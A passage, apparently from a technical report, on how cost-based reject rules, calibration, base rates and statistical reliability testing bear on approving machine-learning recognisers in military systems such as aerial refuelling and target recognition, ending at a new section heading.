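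With $D = 2$ and the other costs as before, the controller acts above 0.98, withholds below 0.20 and refers everything in between. This is a form of Chow's reject rule. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on such rules to 1970 papers by Chow and Hellman. In the version Rabanser sets out, every mistake costs the same, but here wrongly acting costs ten times as much as wrongly withholding.

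Operators also make mistakes, and engineers have to add the average cost of those mistakes to $D$. If that average is 3, $D$ rises to 5, and the controller should act when confidence is above 0.95 and withhold when it is below 0.50. The cost of referral can also depend on whether the box is right. If the operator's takeover delays a contact that would have succeeded, referring a right box might cost 5 and referring a wrong one 2. The thresholds are then about 0.95 and 0.29.

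Referral is worthwhile only if $D$ is less than $WM/(W+M)$, which is about 9.1 in this example. Above that, the middle band disappears and the threshold for acting falls back to 0.91. A drone that followed the rule would therefore act on weaker evidence when jamming had cut it off from its operator than when the operator was available. Its designers can prevent this by programming it not to act, or to keep the 0.98 threshold, whenever the link fails.

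Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, tested a rule of this kind on language models that control robots. For each written instruction, the rule determines whether the robot should execute it, ask a question or refuse. The penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for asking about a clear one. On household instructions, the average penalty was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler approaches, and the rule approved none of the 142 unsafe test instructions for execution. In settings for which Derner had not fitted the rule, its penalty was significantly lower in 19 of 36 comparisons and never significantly higher. The tests covered only decisions about text and did not involve moving a robot.

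### The price of a wrong score

The rule requires the true probability, but the controller has only the score. Suppose boxes scored just above 0.98 are right only 90% of the time. Acting on one then has an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 = 10, compared with 9 for discarding it and 2 for referring it. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant errors.

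An error in the score changes the decision only if it moves the score across a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold at 0.8, where it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. In the refuelling example, a score of 0.60 that should be 0.45 leads to referral either way. The expected calibration error still includes this gap, so a network's scores may lead to good decisions even when that error is high. A network with a low calibration error may also be overconfident at the scores where the controller starts to act. An authority would learn more from the accuracy of outputs scored near 0.98 and near 0.20 than from the expected calibration error.

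That evidence is sufficient only while the costs stay the same. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) warns that a model calibrated at a single threshold may be very unreliable at other scores. If a commander doubles $D$ because the operators are busy, the thresholds move to 0.96 and 0.40, and engineers may not have checked the scores there. A model calibrated over the whole range can still be used with the new costs. Calibration is harder to check when the stakes are higher. If $W$ is 10,000, the controller should act only when the score is above 0.9998, and engineers have to distinguish an error rate of one in 5,000 from one in 500.

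The scores must also be fine-grained enough. One of Derner's alternatives estimated confidence by asking a model the same question ten times and counting the answers, which were often unanimous. Calibration gives every unanimous vote for the same answer the same probability, and if that probability is below the threshold, the robot never acts. With two of the six model configurations, the robot never executed a clear instruction for this reason.

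Chow's rule also doesn't reject an unfamiliar aircraft that receives a score of 0.99. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that screens out such inputs before they reach the network, so engineers can see why the system declined an image. The filter misses any unfamiliar input that its out-of-distribution detector fails to flag.

### Choosing a point on the risk-coverage curve

In selective prediction, a model may decline to answer when its confidence score is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. To draw a risk-coverage curve, engineers sort the test outputs by score and plot the selective risk at each level of coverage. Each threshold corresponds to one point on the curve, called the operating point.

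The table shows an invented curve for 1,000 outputs, each of which the system either acts on or refers. If $R(c)$ is the selective risk at coverage $c$, the average loss per output is $W c R(c) + D(1-c)$, with $W = 100$ and $D = 2$ as before.

| Coverage | Errors acted on | Selective risk | Error rate among the outputs just added | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.20 |
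| 70% | 5 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 1.10 |
| 80% | 8 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1.20 |
| 90% | 20 | 2.2% | 12% | 2.20 |
| 100% | 70 | 7.0% | 50% | 7.00 |

Of the coverage levels in the table, 70% gives the lowest expected loss. Raising coverage to 80% adds 100 outputs that are wrong 3% of the time, so the expected loss on each is 3 if the system acts on it and 2 if it refers it. Referring these outputs is better even though the selective risk at 80% coverage is 1%, well below the 2% at which referral becomes better than acting. In general, engineers should lower the threshold until the outputs they are adding have an error rate of $D/W$.

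A risk target that ignores costs can lead to a poor operating point. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, set a target of at most 5% errors among accepted answers, and certified a threshold with 1,000 calibration images. At that threshold, the network answered 84.82% of the test images with an error rate of 2.05%, and the other 15% contained about three-quarters of its mistakes. With $W = 100$ and $D = 2$, however, the accepted answers would cost an average of 2.05 each, slightly more than the cost of 2 for referring an image to a person. Gogulapati stresses that the target, the statistical bound used for certification and the observed error rate are separate numbers. The bound has to be below the target, which is hard to achieve with few calibration images. With 250, a score based on distance from the training data could not meet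 the 5% target at any threshold, so the system would have answered nothing. These results come from one network and one dataset.

Rabanser compares such curves with a perfect ordering, in which every wrong answer scores lower than every right one. Gogulapati's network was wrong on 708 of 10,000 test images, so a perfect ordering would let it answer almost 93% of them without a mistake. Rabanser attributes the gap between actual and perfect ordering to five sources, including noise in the data, the limits of the model and ranking errors.

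Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) warns that a method can score well on this measure because it is better at 50% to 70% coverage, even if it is worse at 80%, where the system will run. This happened in the paper's experiment with Monte Carlo dropout. The paper also measures errors on critical classes separately. A target recogniser needs this separate measure because mistaking an ambulance for a tank is far worse than mistaking a missile launcher for a tank.

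### When targets are rare

The share of a detector's alerts that are correct also depends on how common targets are. Suppose a detector flags 95% of targets and 5% of everything else. Among 10,000 objects, half of them targets, it raises 4,750 correct alerts and 250 false ones, so 95% of its alerts are correct. If only 100 of the 10,000 are targets, the same detector raises 95 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so 16% are correct. With the costs used above, the average cost per alert in this second case is about 84 for acting, 2 for referring and 1.6 for ignoring, so the rule would have the system ignore every alert.

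People often overlook base rates. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of Heuer's CIA book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), describes an experiment about a pilot who identifies an attacking fighter as Cambodian. The pilot is right 80% of the time in tests, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and only 15% are Cambodian. Many people put the probability that the fighter was Cambodian at 80%. The correct figure is 41%, because out of every 100 fighters, the pilot would identify 29 as Cambodian, of which 12 would be Cambodian and 17 Vietnamese.

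Elkan proves how to correct a probability for a new base rate. If $p$ is right where a share $b$ of objects are targets, the probability $p'$ where the share is $b'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

Suppose a system gives an object a score of 0.98, calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of targets and other objects. Where only one object in a hundred is a target, that score corresponds to a probability of 0.33, so the system should refer the case instead of acting. The original score would have to be about 0.9998 for the corrected probability to reach 0.98.

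The correction assumes that targets and other objects each still look as they did in the test set. An opponent who uses decoys breaks this assumption and also changes the base rate. Someone also has to estimate the new base rate, often from uncertain intelligence. If the base rate is 5% instead of 1%, the corrected score is 0.72.

### Reed's proposal for a military standard

*Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), by Major Ayla Reed of the US Air Force, proposes a US military standard under which every piece of data in military systems would carry a metadata tag stating its uncertainty. The standard would apply even to equipment without AI, such as a fault-code reader used in F-16 maintenance, because a learned model might use its data later. Commanders could then set in advance the certainty required for each kind of action.

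Reed gives the example of a system that matches infrared sensor data to objects in space. If the match is more than 95% certain, the system updates the catalogue of space objects automatically. If the match is between 75% and 95% certain, the system can look for a match in signals intelligence that is also more than 75% certain, or ask a person to verify the identification.

The tiers have the same form as Chow's rule, but Reed does not derive them from costs. An upper threshold of 95% implies that a wrong catalogue entry costs 20 times as much as a human check. Discarding matches below 75% would imply that losing a correct match costs only a third more than a check. Those ratios might suit a catalogue entry that someone can correct the next day, but they would be reckless for a decision to fire.

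The tags could also be wrong. The Air Force recogniser that was right perhaps 25% of the time would have tagged its outputs as 90% certain, and Reed's proposal includes no test that would expose this. Even accurate tags can mislead when the base rate changes. If half the candidate matches in the calibration data were correct but only one in a hundred is correct in service, a 95% tag should read 16%. A standard could deal with this by requiring each tag to be accompanied by the test data and base rate on which it is based.

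Combining the tags is harder. Reed describes a drone watching a possible target, where the sensor may be inaccurate, someone may have tampered with the video, or bad intelligence may have sent the drone to the wrong place. If the sensor, video and intelligence each have a 95% chance of being sound, and they fail independently, the chance that all three are sound is 0.95³, or 86%. With six such items, it is 74%, below Reed's lower tier. If the failures are related, the individual tags don't determine the combined probability, which for three items could be anywhere from 85% to 95%.

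Reed suggests using the standard formula for propagating measurement errors, which requires the rate at which the result changes with each input. This works for quantities such as a position, where an error of two metres in one input might shift the result by one metre. A label such as "tank" or "truck" has no such rate of change. Reed expects the calculation to be feasible for operations by a wing or battalion but perhaps not for a whole campaign, and accepts that the combined uncertainty may grow too large for the number to be useful. Reed argues that even then, commanders could use the tags to see which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty. That is a good reason to record the tags, but not to act automatically on the combined figure.

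### Who sets the costs

Derner describes the costs in *CATWAY* as a preference set by the robot's operator, not an estimate. Test data can show how often a recogniser mistakes an ambulance for a tank, but someone has to judge how many missed tanks would be as bad as one such mistake. Reed proposes that the Department of Defense set minimum certainty levels for categories of action and that commanders define when a machine may decide. This gives the choice to people who are accountable for the result, which developers who choose a default threshold usually are not. The authority that approves the system also needs to know the costs, because changing them changes how often the system acts wrongly.

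Asking experts for a threshold may give a very different answer from asking them how harmful each kind of error is. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, review studies of how likely tuberculosis must be before a doctor treats it without further tests. Calculating this threshold from the harms of the disease and the treatment gives about 2% to 3%. Most doctors said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation is that they consider a death caused by unnecessary treatment worse than a death from untreated disease. In a study of 28 health workers in Rwanda, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% the workers gave by intuition.

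A commander may likewise think it worse to kill a civilian by mistake than to let a missile launcher escape and kill someone later. A calculation that counts only deaths leaves this out. The commander can include it by raising $W$, but the tuberculosis studies suggest that the resulting threshold may still differ from the one the commander would choose directly. It would be sensible to ask the commander for both $W$ and a threshold, and to investigate any difference between the calculated and chosen thresholds before fixing the rule.

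### Harms that should not be traded

Some people object to the whole calculation. If the actions are strikes, then at a confidence of exactly 0.98 the rule treats 1,000 strikes, 20 of them wrongful, as equivalent to interrupting an operator with 1,000 referrals. The people who would be struck have no say in that trade-off. The rule can also justify acting on very weak evidence when the target is valuable. If missing the target is assigned a loss of 1,000 and nobody is available for referral, the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9%, so under the rule the system should strike on a 10% chance of being right.

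Defenders of expected cost can reply that any threshold below certainty allows some wrongful actions. A commander who insists on 0.99 when referral costs 2 has implicitly set $W$ at 200, and writing that number down lets others challenge it. This is a good argument for stating the costs, but it does not justify lowering the standard of evidence for a more valuable target. A force can set a minimum probability that applies however valuable the target is, and use costs only to decide whether to be stricter.

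A minimum probability still depends on a trustworthy estimate, and poor data can make a danger look small. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, warn that the calculated probability of a satellite collision can give a false sense of safety when the satellites' positions are very uncertain. Suppose the best estimate is that two objects will meet exactly, and they collide if they pass within 10 metres of each other. If the typical position error is 10 metres in each direction, the probability of a collision is 39%. If the error is a kilometre, the probability falls to one in 20,000, because the calculation spreads the possible positions over a much larger area.

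Michael Balch, who has studied this problem, would reverse the burden of proof. C4ISRNET's *We don't really know what we don't know in orbit* (2020) quotes his standard for each close approach: "Prove to me this conjunction will not result in a collision." Operators who followed it would move their satellites more often and use more fuel. The equivalent rule for a target recogniser would require positive evidence that an object is not an ambulance. A low score for "ambulance" would not be enough, because a recogniser with 50 classes may give each one 2% when the image is blurred.

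One of the three categories of action in Reed's proposal is things a machine may never do by itself, however high its confidence score.

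## How many trials an approval needs

Before a force lets a machine act by itself, an authority must decide whether to release it. That decision depends on a claim about many future uses, for example that the refuelling network fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches. Engineers can test such a claim once they define a trial and a failure. Here, a trial is one approach by a receiver, and a failure occurs when the network outputs a box far enough off to make the boom's path unsafe.

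### Clean trials

Suppose the network fails in each approach with probability $p$, whatever happened in the others. It then completes $n$ approaches without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1 in 1,000, engineers choose $n$ so that a network failing at exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of a clean run:

$$0.999^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2$$

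The test therefore requires 2,995 clean approaches. Since $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3, the number for any small failure rate $p$ is about $3/p$. The 95% means that the test would pass a network with a failure rate of $p$ or higher at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this network is good enough, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

If the plan allows one failure, engineers add the probability of exactly one:

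$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} \le 0.05$$

This takes about 4,740 approaches but is less likely to reject a good network. A network that fails once in 10,000 approaches, a tenth of the allowed rate, would fail the shorter test 26% of the time and the longer one 8% of the time.

Developers have to set the test plan before they start. Suppose a network's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and after every failure the developers retrain it, without improving it, and restart the test. They have a 40% chance of getting a clean run within ten attempts, so the authority needs to know about the abandoned tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes a method whose confidence intervals hold whenever the testers stop, but a repaired program's failure rate may still need certifying. It also warns that an estimated rate of 0.003 does not by itself show that a program exceeds a limit of 0.001. With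 3 failures in 1,000 trials, the 95% lower bound is about 0.0008, so the program may be within the limit, but with 30 in 10,000 the bound is 0.0022, so the program is almost certainly over it.

### One failure in a billion hours

For civil airliners, a common target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this target is not absurd. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure. But showing by testing that the target is met would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 3,400 years for a hundred aircraft flying day and night.

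Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examined the ways engineers at the time hoped to shorten such tests. One was to extrapolate from the improvement seen during debugging. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after testers had removed one bug and 0.0008 after they had removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. The 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

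Running the tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, a test at this level takes about 1.3 years. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that speed would save no time. Testers can speed up tests of an image recogniser by processing recorded images on many computers at once, but someone must still fly to collect the images and establish the right answer for each.

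Redundancy helps most when the components fail independently, which is hard to demonstrate. Suppose three separately written programs vote once a second, and each fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they don't, Butler and Finelli calculate that the probability of failure in an hour could be as high as about 1%. Demonstrating independence at this level would take as long as testing the whole system. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Networks trained on the same images have even more in common than separately written programs do.

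Littlewood and Strigini also ask what an observer should believe after $t_0$ hours without a failure. They describe the observer's prior belief about the failure rate by a gamma distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. The probability of surviving another $t$ hours is then

$$\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a$$

With $a = 1$, $b$ works like a number of failure-free hours observed before the test. An observer with no prior opinion has $b = 0$, and after 1,000 failure-free hours of testing should give even odds on another 1,000. To give even odds on a million failure-free hours after the same test, the observer needs $b = 999{,}000$, so nearly all the confidence must exist before testing starts.

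A good track record is not enough to demonstrate the required reliability. If a development method has succeeded in all $n$ earlier projects and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short. Mathematical proofs help, but they apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that it does not need software this reliable. They accept the use of computers that bring new benefits, as in fly-by-wire aircraft, but want the risk analysis to account for how little reliability anyone can demonstrate.

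The argument is convincing for extreme targets, but it does not rule out statistical testing for the more modest targets that many military components have. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because the sophistication that protects a crew from the enemy also makes faults more likely. Writing at Dstl, Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in all, so standards are unlikely to require such measurement. Engineers who only follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk.

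### Frames from the same flight

Developers often count camera frames instead of approaches, which gives much larger numbers, but frames from the same flight are not independent trials. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single frame's result (1 for a failure, 0 for a success) and $\rho$ the correlation between two frames from the same flight. The number of failures in a flight of $m$ frames then has variance $m\sigma^2[1+(m-1)\rho]$, compared with $m\sigma^2$ for independent frames. A test of $n$ frames is therefore worth only

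$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 10,000 frames from 50 flights, $m$ is 200. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the effective sample is 10,000/20.9, or about 480. A clean test then shows a failure rate below roughly 0.6% per frame, whereas 10,000 independent frames would have shown one below 0.03%. (The formula is exact for the variance of the measured rate and approximate for this bound.)

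Recording more frames on the same 50 flights hardly increases the effective sample, because even a million frames would be equivalent to only about 500 independent ones. Reaching an effective sample of 2,995 requires more flights, 313 in total at 200 frames per flight.

Engineers cannot estimate $\rho$ from a clean test, because there are no failures to compare. They have to estimate it from something else, such as smaller errors in the position of the box, or assume the worst case, in which all the frames from a flight succeed or fail together. In that case, 50 clean flights show only that the failure rate is below 5.8%. Flights can also resemble one another, for instance if they all took place over the same range in the same dry month.

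### What an assessor must believe beforehand

Littlewood and Strigini's formula allows a shorter test if there are already good reasons to trust the component. But Bayesian calculations normally need a complete prior distribution, and nobody can justify the exact shape of one. With few or no failures in the data, that shape strongly affects the answer.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, introduced an approach now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses whichever prior distribution is most pessimistic while still agreeing with them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to driverless cars. The assessor has confidence $\theta$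 that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, and wants to show that it is below a less demanding bound $p$. After $n$ clean trials, the most pessimistic prior puts the good systems exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the bad ones just above $p$, where they are hardest to expose. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence that the rate is below $p$ is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

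For the refuelling network, let the goal be 1 failure in 10,000 approaches and the bound 1 in 1,000.

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Clean approaches for 95% confidence in the bound |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| Classical test, no prior | 2,995 |

An assessor with 95% prior confidence would need no trials, so an authority should examine the prior as closely as the test. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for fatal accidents. Showing that a car is as safe as a human driver takes 275 million fatality-free miles in the classical test, 69 million with 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer, and 476 million with 10% confidence. No number of fatality-free miles can support a claim better than $\varepsilon$.

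They suggest that 90% might be justified if a simple, conventionally verified safety system backs up the learned part and similar systems with similar verification have done well. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, add independent test results, robustness analyses and structured interviews with experts to these grounds. They advise repeating the calculation with other values if experts disagree. A figure of 90% would be hard to defend for a target recogniser that has no such safety system and faces an opponent trying to fool it.

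A single failure greatly increases the number of trials this method requires. If the refuelling network fails once, and the assessor can rule out only failure rates below one in a million, the number of approaches needed rises from 830 to about 7,660. This happens because a pessimist can suppose that any network meeting the goal would almost never fail, so even one failure suggests that this network does not meet it.

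Salako and Muhammad show that poor record-keeping can hide this effect. They consider a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, and compare assessors who know the type of each failure with assessors who know only the total. After a single failure, assessors who know only the total can regain 95% confidence with further clean operation. Those who know the type may never regain it, unless they can show that both types of failure have probabilities well above zero even in good monitors. Without that evidence, a good monitor might be one that never misses a danger, so a single miss would count heavily against the monitor. The more optimistic result comes from discarding information, so operators should record the type of every failure.

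In one of Salako and Muhammad's models, the assessor is not certain that successive trial results are independent. Confidence rises at first as clean trials accumulate, then falls towards zero, because a very long clean run may just mean that conditions have stayed easy. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that testing is futile unless the assessor starts with enough confidence, because even good results will eventually reduce that confidence. These are worst cases, and real assessors need not be so suspicious, but some suspicion is warranted after a month of clean trials over a sunny desert.

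### Comparing a measured rate with a requirement

Safety requirements for detectors often set a minimum recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. Herd and Burton object to using a single measured value, because the size of the test, the size of the dataset and the model's calibration all affect how far engineers can trust it. Kelly's example is a detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. The measured value would meet a requirement of 95%, but the 95% lower bound, about 94.9%, would not.

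Kelly and the Fraunhofer researchers Herd and Burton express such results in Subjective Logic, a calculus that splits confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With $r$ successes and $s$ failures, these are

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \quad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \quad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

For the cone detector, belief is 0.9558, disbelief is 0.0434 and uncertainty is 0.0008. The uncertainty is tiny because it reflects only the number of cones, so Kelly adds more to allow for doubts about the dataset's quality. In a worked example from Fraunhofer, a measured recall of 98% falls to a cautious estimate of 96%, and to about 95% once the model's calibration is taken into account. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) extend the approach to checking whether a learned function meets its safety requirements. The method makes doubts about the data visible, but someone has to judge how large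 they are.

*CUBICS* applies the same formulas separately to each situation, such as rain at night. When the situation is uncertain, it divides the evidence among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If the probability of rain is 0.8, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. The overall estimate weights each situation by how often it occurs.

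The researchers first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates converged on the true rates but remained less certain for the rare situations. The researchers then tested a YOLOv12 object detector on 10,000 validation images from BDD100K, a set of driving scenes. It found 65% of all people, and 65% of those in clear daylight. Its estimated recall, the share of people it finds, was 58% on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 of 22 people, for an estimated recall of 25%. Combining the estimates for each situation gave the same overall recall as pooling all the data, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty, because the pooled figure does not account for how little is known about the rare situations.

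If the 22 cases were independent, the 95% interval for recall in fog would run from about 8% to 45%. This is precise enough to show that the detector does worse in fog, but not how much worse. The estimate stayed between 22% and 28% when the prior assumption was changed. Mislabelled weather distorted the estimate more, because clear-day results recorded as fog made the detector look better in fog.

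Dividing the evidence this way requires many more trials. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of eight situations takes 23,960 failure-free trials, and each new condition with two values doubles the number of situations. *CUBICS* also never discounts old results, counts every missed pedestrian equally, and does not cover situations that nobody listed, such as the appearance of a new decoy.

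### Simulated trials

Simulation allows more trials, including in fog. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, distinguish tests meant to find faults from tests meant to estimate risk. Simulators are suited to finding faults because engineers can stage rare and dangerous situations. But removing many faults does not necessarily make a system much safer. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

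To estimate risk, engineers also have to weight the simulated results by how often each situation occurs in service. Even then, the estimate is only as good as the simulator. Let $d$ be the share of approaches that the network would get right in the simulator but wrong in the air. Then

$$\text{real failure rate} \le \text{simulated failure rate} + d$$

A billion simulated approaches can shrink the first term almost to zero without affecting $d$. To show that $d$ is below 1 in 1,000, engineers would have to fly 2,995 approaches, reproduce each one in the simulator and find no such disagreement. Those flights would already test the network directly, so the extra work is worthwhile only if $d$ stays small for later networks. A retrained network may rely on exactly the details that the simulator renders poorly. Zhao and colleagues propose a formal measure of how well simulated tests estimate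 real risk, but describe it as a first step. For now, simulated results are more useful as part of the prior evidence than as substitutes for real trials.

### What survives retraining

A test result applies only to the weights that engineers tested. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to periods between significant changes, such as further training or new decision thresholds. Even a small repair to conventional software is risky because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make the software.

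In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues calculate how much evidence from an old version an assessor can keep, depending on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse. The table gives their results for a car whose old version has driven 69 million fatality-free miles. It also gives the results of applying the same theorem to a refuelling network whose old version has completed 830 clean approaches. In both cases the assessor had 90% prior confidence that the old version met its goal.

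| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles | Further clean approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | about 240 |
| 80% | 170 million | about 2,190 |

If the assessor has 80% confidence in the comparison between the two versions, the new version needs more testing than the old one did. The assessor had direct evidence that the old version met its goal, but has only the comparison for the new one. If the comparison is wrong, the old version's success is not evidence about the new one. For a retrained network, 99% confidence in the comparison would need strong evidence, because training can change every weight at once.

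*Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) applies evidence from before a change to the system after it, relying partly on prior confidence that the system has no faults. That confidence might be reasonable for a simple monitor, but not for a recogniser, which everyone expects to make some mistakes.

Engineers cannot drive a car's old test miles again with new software, but they can run a new recogniser on all the old images in a few hours. The results count as a fresh test if the developers have not used those images for training or to decide what to fix. Replay works less well for the whole refuelling system, because a different box from the new network would have moved the boom differently and changed the next image. If a unit retrains its recogniser because of a new decoy, the archive contains no pictures of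 that decoy, so the count of clean trials against it starts at zero. Replaying the old images can show that the network still recognises familiar targets.

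## Experiments on confidence scores when conditions change

Researchers test a recognition network on data that differ from its training data in a known way and compare its confidence scores with its accuracy, because old images cannot show how the scores behave in fog, at a new radar angle or against a new decoy. If scores and accuracy both fall, the system refers more cases to its operator and does little harm, but if accuracy falls while the scores stay high, it acts on wrong outputs.

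### Benchmarks on images and engineering data

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of confidence estimates under data shift. Deep ensembles consistently beat other methods as the shift grew, according to *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Temperature scaling worked on familiar data but often failed under even a moderate shift.

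Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found the same weakness in models tested on satellite and aerial images, which are fairly similar to military surveillance images. They added a simple classifier to each of 16 encoders (networks that turn an image into features) and tested them on four sets of labelled scenes. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels of severity. On clean images, average accuracy was 84% and the expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.04. At the middle level of cloud, accuracy fell to 34%, and all but one encoder had an ECE above 0.2. At the highest level, accuracy was 15% and the ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Almost every model became overconfident.

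Calibration on clean images did not predict which encoder would be best calibrated under moderate cloud. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the rankings are identical and values around 0 mean they are unrelated. Temperature scaling did not help either. For encoders trained on images of the Earth, the expected calibration error (ECE) under moderate cloud was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after it. A classifier based on Gaussian processes, a statistical method with built-in uncertainty, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

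The benefit of selective prediction also shrank to zero as the corruption grew. On clean images, discarding the least confident 10% of answers had raised the accuracy of the rest. A referral rule like those used for the boom controller would therefore have passed many of the wrong answers as safe to act on.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results. The researchers trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on real shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner or of country. Ensembles were better calibrated than single models with every calibration method tested. For single models, the best remedy was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images. This lowered calibration error under shift but sometimes raised it considerably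 on familiar images. For ensembles, it often made calibration worse.

Lehmann and colleagues found that ensembles helped only partly, and for one encoder made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. This is compatible with the result from Roschewitz and colleagues, who combined separately trained models, often of different designs. The five members of each Lehmann ensemble shared the same encoder and differed only in the final classifier, so they were unlikely to disagree when cloud distorted the features. A developer who wants an ensemble to detect trouble should therefore vary more than the last layer. Ensembles also take more computation to train, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) attributes much of their apparent advantage to that extra computation.

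*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) shows that calibrating on familiar data fails when conditions change because it assumes too high an accuracy in the new conditions. The paper proposes estimating the new accuracy from unlabelled images, which a force can often collect long before anyone has identified what they show. The estimate applies to a whole dataset, so it can lower scores that are too high on average but cannot identify which ones are wrong. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that adjusting scores after training can worsen their calibration under severe shifts.

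Prediction intervals also became less reliable when conditions changed. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. One task was to predict the remaining life of a jet engine that was developing a fault absent from the training data. Each method aimed to produce intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. On familiar data, the conformal methods' intervals did so at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. Under the hardest shifts, the average fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return an interval, and no method ranked consistently above the others.

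The methods failed in different ways. Intervals from tree-based models stopped widening beyond the range of the training data. Gaussian processes sometimes achieved full coverage, but with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of values. Ensembles correctly identified which predictions were worse but underestimated how much worse. The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, gave no answer for 85% of the hard cases and came close to 95% coverage on the rest. But when predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data, it covered only 67% of the few cases it answered. Giving no answer is reasonable when the calibration data contain nothing relevant, but the aircraft then needs another way to get one.

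Choosing a method is even harder when the dataset is small. Zhan and colleagues trained six methods repeatedly on random samples of different sizes. On data about the energy efficiency of buildings, Monte Carlo dropout almost certainly beat ensembles with 50 training examples, but ensembles did better with 200. A force with a few hundred images of a rare missile launcher therefore cannot assume that the method that performs best on a large benchmark will also perform best on its own data.

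### Radar images of vehicles

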